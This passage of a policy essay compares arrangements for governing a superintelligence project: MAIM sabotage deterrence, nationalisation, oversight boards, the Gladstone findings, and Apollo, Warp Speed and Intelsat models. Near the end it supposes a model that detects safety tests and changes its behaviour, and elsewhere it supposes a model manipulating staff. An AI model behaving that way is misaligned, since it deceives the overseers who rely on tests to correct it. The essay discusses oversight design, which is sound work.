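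Mutual assured destruction deterred the superpowers from attacking each other because both would have been destroyed. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would similarly deter countries from trying to seize sole control of superintelligence, because they would expect rivals to wreck the project before it was finished. The rivals would start with secret sabotage, and if that failed they could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. If governments would behave this way, an AI Manhattan Project is a poor plan, because it would announce the bid for control and give saboteurs an obvious target.

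Deterrence needs a line that each side can see the other crossing. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. He expects such a fleet to take months to reach superintelligence, so there would be time to detect and disrupt it.

The most detailed criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to this kind of AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the theory against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems with most of them. Three of the problems are especially serious:

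- **The line is hard to see.** AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no moment at which a lab clearly crosses it. A lab might also cross it by accident, since a model that is better at programming in general is usually better at AI research too. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do.
- **Sabotage mostly causes delay.** A lab that discovers tampering can go back to an earlier copy of its model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11 per cent of the machines it could have. An attack on chips spread over many sites might do no better.
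- **Delay may not be enough to deter anyone.** A government that thinks it is competing for permanent control of the world will probably accept a setback of a few months. Its rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and the risk of war would rise.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to accept inspections, which would make it easier to tell when a country had crossed the line. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a country can't make a believable threat about a line it can't yet monitor. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That would be easier to check but would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

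In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford raises similar doubts and adds that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. He also finds it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. MAIM may well be too unstable to recommend, but the prediction that rivals would try to sabotage an AI Manhattan Project could still be correct.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM published in AI Frontiers, responds to RAND researchers who called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". It argues that a country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that a rival who threatens its project is defending itself. That is a reasonable moral argument, but it doesn't help anyone see what is happening inside a foreign laboratory. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary also in AI Frontiers, argues that such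 monitoring is harder than MAIM assumes.

Good security would create a further problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival would have no milder option than threatening them with missiles. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about espionage. Protecting the weights, the first of Aschenbrenner's aims, therefore works against the last, keeping the peace.

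A private lab close to superintelligence would also alarm China, which might not care who owned it. MAIM is therefore an argument against any race for sole control, including one between companies. But a military project would be harder to present as an ordinary business, and its generals would have more ways to retaliate against an attack. In tabletop exercises described by MIRI, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects without stopping them. That may be the most realistic outcome, and it would be bad for safety because both sides would be developing superintelligence while their rivals tampered with it.

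### The nationalisation debate

Nationalisation became a mainstream topic in 2026, but people meant different things by it. Altman said that it might be better for a government to build AGI when he was answering questions from the public on X, many of which he felt were prompted by the threat of nationalisation. He then called for "a close partnership" between governments and the companies, according to SoylentNews. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* overstates his hedged remark by presenting it as a statement that the industry should expect nationalisation.

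Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned at a summit held by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the government would nationalise Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took everyone's office jobs and also refused to help the military. In June he told CNBC that full nationalisation would be the mainstream position on the American left within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*). Karp may be right about the politics, but Palantir has built its business on helping the military, so his first warning is also an argument for other technology companies to follow its example.

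His June remark was about Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, who wants the public to own half of each large AI company. Senior officials in the Trump administration have also held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Adam Thierer reports and opposes both in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft", and thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

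Thierer's main argument is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. In a market, people find out because many firms try different ideas and the firms with bad ones fail. If the government were a part-owner, officials would have to decide which firms and technical methods to support, and he expects them to choose badly and protect what they had chosen. He would deal with the risks through ordinary regulation and broad taxes. His argument is good for most products but less convincing for superintelligence, because people may not survive a failure to learn from it.

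Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, reaches the opposite conclusion. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men cannot be left in charge of it. One of his examples is a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block the release of any model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is probably unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product doesn't make smaller harms legal. His objection to Anthropic proposing the threshold is stronger, because the public can't see inside the labs and the company was helping to write a rule it would have to obey.

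Neither writer's argument leads to military command. Thierer is against government direction of any kind, and Ackerman's complaint is about private owners. Ownership and command are separate choices, and governments have combined them in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who owns the work | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project from 1943 | The government | The Army, under a committee with a civilian chairman |
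| The Atomic Energy Commission from 1947 | The government | Five civilian commissioners |
| Aschenbrenner's joint venture | Companies and the government | A national security chain of command |
| Sanders's proposal | Private investors and the public, half each | Depends on the votes that come with the public's shares |
| A small public stake without votes | Mostly private investors | The companies |

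Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours something like the last row. The government would receive non-voting shares in labs that benefit from public computers, energy or defence contracts. It could put the returns into a fund for retraining or for giving schools access to AI, or pay them directly to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money. He thinks this would also help the companies, because people who share in the profits may be more willing to accept the technology.

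A stake like this would share the money more widely but do very little for safety, because it gives the public no say over what the labs build. It might even do some harm, because a government that profits from AI has a reason to go easy on the companies, as the Energy Department arguably did at Rocky Flats. A tax on all large companies would raise money without tying the government's income to the success of a few labs, which is a point in Thierer's favour.

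Full public ownership under civilian control would address more of Ackerman's complaint, because the owners would be accountable to voters. But the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept making weapons with the Army's contractors, so civilian ownership doesn't guarantee that the work will be peaceful or that different contractors will do it.

The Pentagon can also control an AI company without owning it. When it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, it was trying to decide what the company's model could do, and taxpayers would have received no shares. A programme run that way could leave the profits and most of the expertise with the contractor while the military gave the orders. The public would then have less say than under civilian ownership, and the contractor would still have the usual reasons to want the programme to grow.

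## What arrangements could keep priorities in public hands?

Keeping an AI programme's priorities in public hands would take more than public ownership. Someone who works for neither the contractor nor the office that wants the product also needs the power to refuse the next step, and enough knowledge to use it well. Several people have designed AI projects with such checks, though most were more worried about spies, dictators or loss of control than about contractors.

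### A board that can refuse a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no view on whether the US government should run an AGI project. She asks how to make one less dangerous, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She announces four priorities but sets out only three:

- Keep assessing how hard alignment is, and whether the project is likely to solve it in time.
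- Keep the option of giving up the race if the evidence suggests that nobody can build AGI safely.
- Plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists, including threats from other countries.

Her seven safety features are:

1. Reporting rules, under which technical teams tell the leadership about dangerous capabilities, with protection for staff who dissent.
2. Pause rules, with risk limits set in advance.
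3. A board with legal power over the main decisions.
4. An internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
5. An office, separate from the builders, that tracks China's progress and plans for crises.
6. A project to develop ways of checking that countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
7. A plan for automated research, with limits on how much authority AI systems get and how far they may speed up the work.

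Congress would create the AI board by law. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but the AI board's decisions would be binding.

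The project would have to go to the board before and after the main training run, before staff began using the model internally, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how large the supermajority should be, but under a two-thirds rule a five-member board would need four votes in favour. Any two members could then stop a run, and three members from the president's party could not approve one by themselves.

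Staff could stop a training run much faster than the board could. Anyone on a technical team could halt it by asking one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt would have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. For similar reasons, Toyota gives its assembly workers a cord that stops the production line. The president could order a halt too, but the board would have the final say on whether to resume.

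This is a large improvement on Rocky Flats, where the department that needed the plutonium triggers also supervised the plant. But the board would rule only on technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps it out of decisions about how to use AI because she does not want to give a small group too much power. If a contractor persuaded the Pentagon to direct the project towards weapons the contractor hoped to sell, the board could not object as long as the training was safe.

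Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's. A board that followed its own rules would therefore probably stop the project, perhaps for years. She accepts this, but a president who had started the project to beat China might not. He could appoint more compliant members or try to remove existing ones. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of the bodies she bases her board on.

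### What the Gladstone report found

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) are more concerned with theft and sabotage. They work for Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months, including lab researchers, intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and constitutional lawyers.

They concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly got into every leading American lab. In November 2024 they took a group of former special forces and intelligence personnel round a working AI data centre worth about $2 billion. One of the group described an attack that would cost under $20,000, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. The cheapest versions of this attack would be easy to block, but other weaknesses are built into the sites. Several teams had looked at whether an existing data centre could be made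 secure enough against a foreign state, and tentatively decided that it could not.

Outsiders can't easily check these findings. Nearly all the interviewees are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out long passages to avoid helping attackers. People who agree to talk about a lab's poor security may also be more worried than their colleagues. The repair estimate is more convincing than most of the claims because it came from the person responsible for the site, who had little reason to exaggerate.

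Harris and Harris report, citing dozens of people in government and the labs, that some labs use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. A former OpenAI researcher said that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. Harris and Harris therefore want the project's overseers to talk to researchers directly and constantly, and staff to have a duty to report problems. These measures would make it harder for a contractor to control what the government knows.

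One proposal is to require several leaders to each approve risky training runs, with one representing strategy, another security and another control of the AI. It doesn't specify how many people this would involve or which decisions it would cover. It also comes with a warning that checks take time, and that every extra person who knows the plans could leak them.

Their project would have a less neutral purpose than Hastings-Woodhouse's. Its top priority would be a lead over China, and it would disrupt Chinese AI work from the start. The leader responsible for control could refuse a run, but would work alongside colleagues whose job was to stay ahead.

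### Four models from history

Other writers start from an organisation that has already existed.

| Model | Who sets the priorities | Who may refuse | What contractors decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian commission | Commissioners, under the president and Congress | The commissioners, unless the president overrules them | How to run the laboratories and plants |
| Apollo-style programme | The president and Congress, in public | Not specified in the AI version | Much of the design and construction |
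| Operation Warp Speed | Officials, who define the target and the tests | Officials, who can withhold money or approval | How to reach the target |
| Body modelled on Intelsat | Member governments, with the US holding 52 per cent of the votes | For major decisions, a minority of the founding countries | How to build the model, but not who owns it |

A civilian commission would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created through the McMahon Act. That commission faced a decision similar to the one about superintelligence. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Truman overruled them in January 1950. Scientists had a much better hearing than in 1945, but they still could not stop the programme. The main weakness of this model is that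 the same body does the work and judges it. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell prefer the public, civilian-led Apollo programme as a model. Martell knows the military from the inside, having been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. The two argue that a secret military project would make people suspicious of AI, much as the association with bombs damaged nuclear power. Their programme would pay for uses in schools and hospitals, safety research, technical approaches that companies neglect, shared data, and new power stations.

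Openness would help Congress and journalists see what contractors were asking for. But Chessen and Martell do not say who could stop the work, which is the main gap in their plan. The plan also has so many aims that almost any company could find one that suited its product. Apollo itself had a single aim and a deadline, which it met despite a long safety pause. NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, but it did so only after three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967.

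Operation Warp Speed was the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly. In *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues put its cost at $18 billion and ask which of its features would work for other problems. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes a similar programme in which the government would set the goals and tests, coordinate computing power and provide security, while companies did most of the research. He thinks a forecasting workshop confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, but the workshop had only 11 participants.

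This model depends on a good test. Vaccine makers had to show in large clinical trials that their products worked, and a separate agency judged the results. There is no equivalent trial for AI alignment. Laye's target is a system that makes AI research ten times as productive, so companies would be working towards a capability rather than safety. This target is also close to the point at which Hendrycks thinks rival countries should consider sabotage.

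In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI, which the project would own.

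Each country's share of the votes would match its share of the investment. The United States would have 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that kept to the rules 10 per cent. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the lab or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

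Companies could buy shares but not vote, which is a useful safeguard against contractors. However, if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and would meet the two-thirds threshold by itself. The only real check would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. That check is fairly strong, because any four founders could block a decision.

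Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for putting governments in charge because, if superintelligence arrived quickly, whoever controlled the first project might become a sort of world government, and company boards were not designed for that role. The arrangement would therefore be temporary, so that its members could renegotiate it later.

The main weakness is that the United States would have to accept limits on a technology it already leads in. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, but admits that many such demands look unlikely today. He also worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and holds his view only tentatively. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving the work with companies, encouraging people worldwide to buy shares in them, and having governments set the rules.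 His plan needs less agreement between countries, but would give shareholders who want a return more influence over priorities.

### Writing the contract

All of these bodies, except perhaps a purely state laboratory, would hire companies, so contract terms would matter whichever a government chose.

The government would need engineers who could reject a contractor's work, as the Navy's Polaris office could, but it would struggle to match the salaries that frontier labs pay. Harris and Harris mention one way round this, which is for the Energy Department to sponsor a group of federally funded research centres, independent organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements, to oversee the project. The Air Force has relied on one since 1960, when it set up the non-profit Aerospace Corporation to provide technical direction for missile and space programmes. A private firm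 had done this work before, but its parent company also wanted to sell hardware. For AI, the contract should state that the government's engineers can order changes or stop a run, because a contractor can ignore advice.

A company other than the builder should test the model. The tester would need access to the training records and to the model without its usual safeguards. The board or an inspector general should hire and pay the tester, since one that hopes for more business from the builder has a reason to be lenient. This independence would be hard to arrange in such a small field. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for board members at METR, an independent research organisation, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already commissioned it to evaluate their models.

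Fees are easier to change. In the earlier invented example, a fixed fee, with the government still paying salaries during a pause, would remove the $19 million penalty for testing. The company would have less reason to work quickly, but that may be worth accepting for superintelligence.

But the fee might be only a small part of what the company stood to gain. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could afford the whole project, so they would let private investors profit from any models that were safe to sell. Those investors would want those models sooner, however carefully officials had designed the fee. Harris and Harris also propose that the government pay directly for security, control and oversight, which would at least protect those budgets from the investors. MacAskill's plan goes further. The project would own its models and could give a company commercial rights only by a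 major vote.

Staff also need a safe way to tell Congress if the programme is going wrong. A law passed for the 2013 fiscal year protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress would also have to exempt such reports, and its own questions about safety, from Executive Order 14438, which requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests. Congress could create the exemption by statute, but the president could veto the bill.

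Lobbying is the hardest of these to restrict. The law already bars companies from using federal money to lobby for federal contracts, as Sandia's operator found, but they can still spend their profits on lobbying. A complete ban would probably violate the constitutional right to petition the government. With less legal risk, Congress could require companies to disclose every meeting about the programme's goals, keep their executives off the panels that write its requirements, and make officials wait several years before joining a contractor. A company could still argue for a faster programme, but other people would know about it and could reply.

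### Who would delay the next run?

Suppose a model behaves well in most safety tests, but in a few it seems to detect that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. The contractor's engineers disagree about what this means. The next training run is due to begin on Monday, and some of the engineers want to delay it by three months.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, engineers who wanted to go ahead would have to convince the board, and the risk team would give its own estimate of the danger. The contractor would have no vote. With five members and a two-thirds rule, two doubtful members could delay the run, so unclear results would usually lead to a delay. A president who wanted to hurry would have to persuade the members, replace them or ask Congress to change the law.

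Under a Warp Speed programme, the company would probably decide how to develop the model. Officials could refuse to pay for or approve the finished model, but would not normally control each step towards it. This worked for vaccines partly because the government paid for factories to make doses before the trials had finished. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been wasted without hurting anyone. An AI model might cause harm during training or while the company's staff were using it, so a refusal at the end could come too late.

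Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could decide alone whether to delay a training run, because it would hold 52 per cent of the votes and such a delay is not on his list of major decisions. But the project would also have to follow a safety policy, written long in advance and approved by two-thirds of the votes, which could require a pause whenever test results were unclear. If the United States went ahead anyway, the leaders of the other founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. MacAskill included these in case the United States tried to take over the project, so an ally might hesitate to use one over a disputed test.
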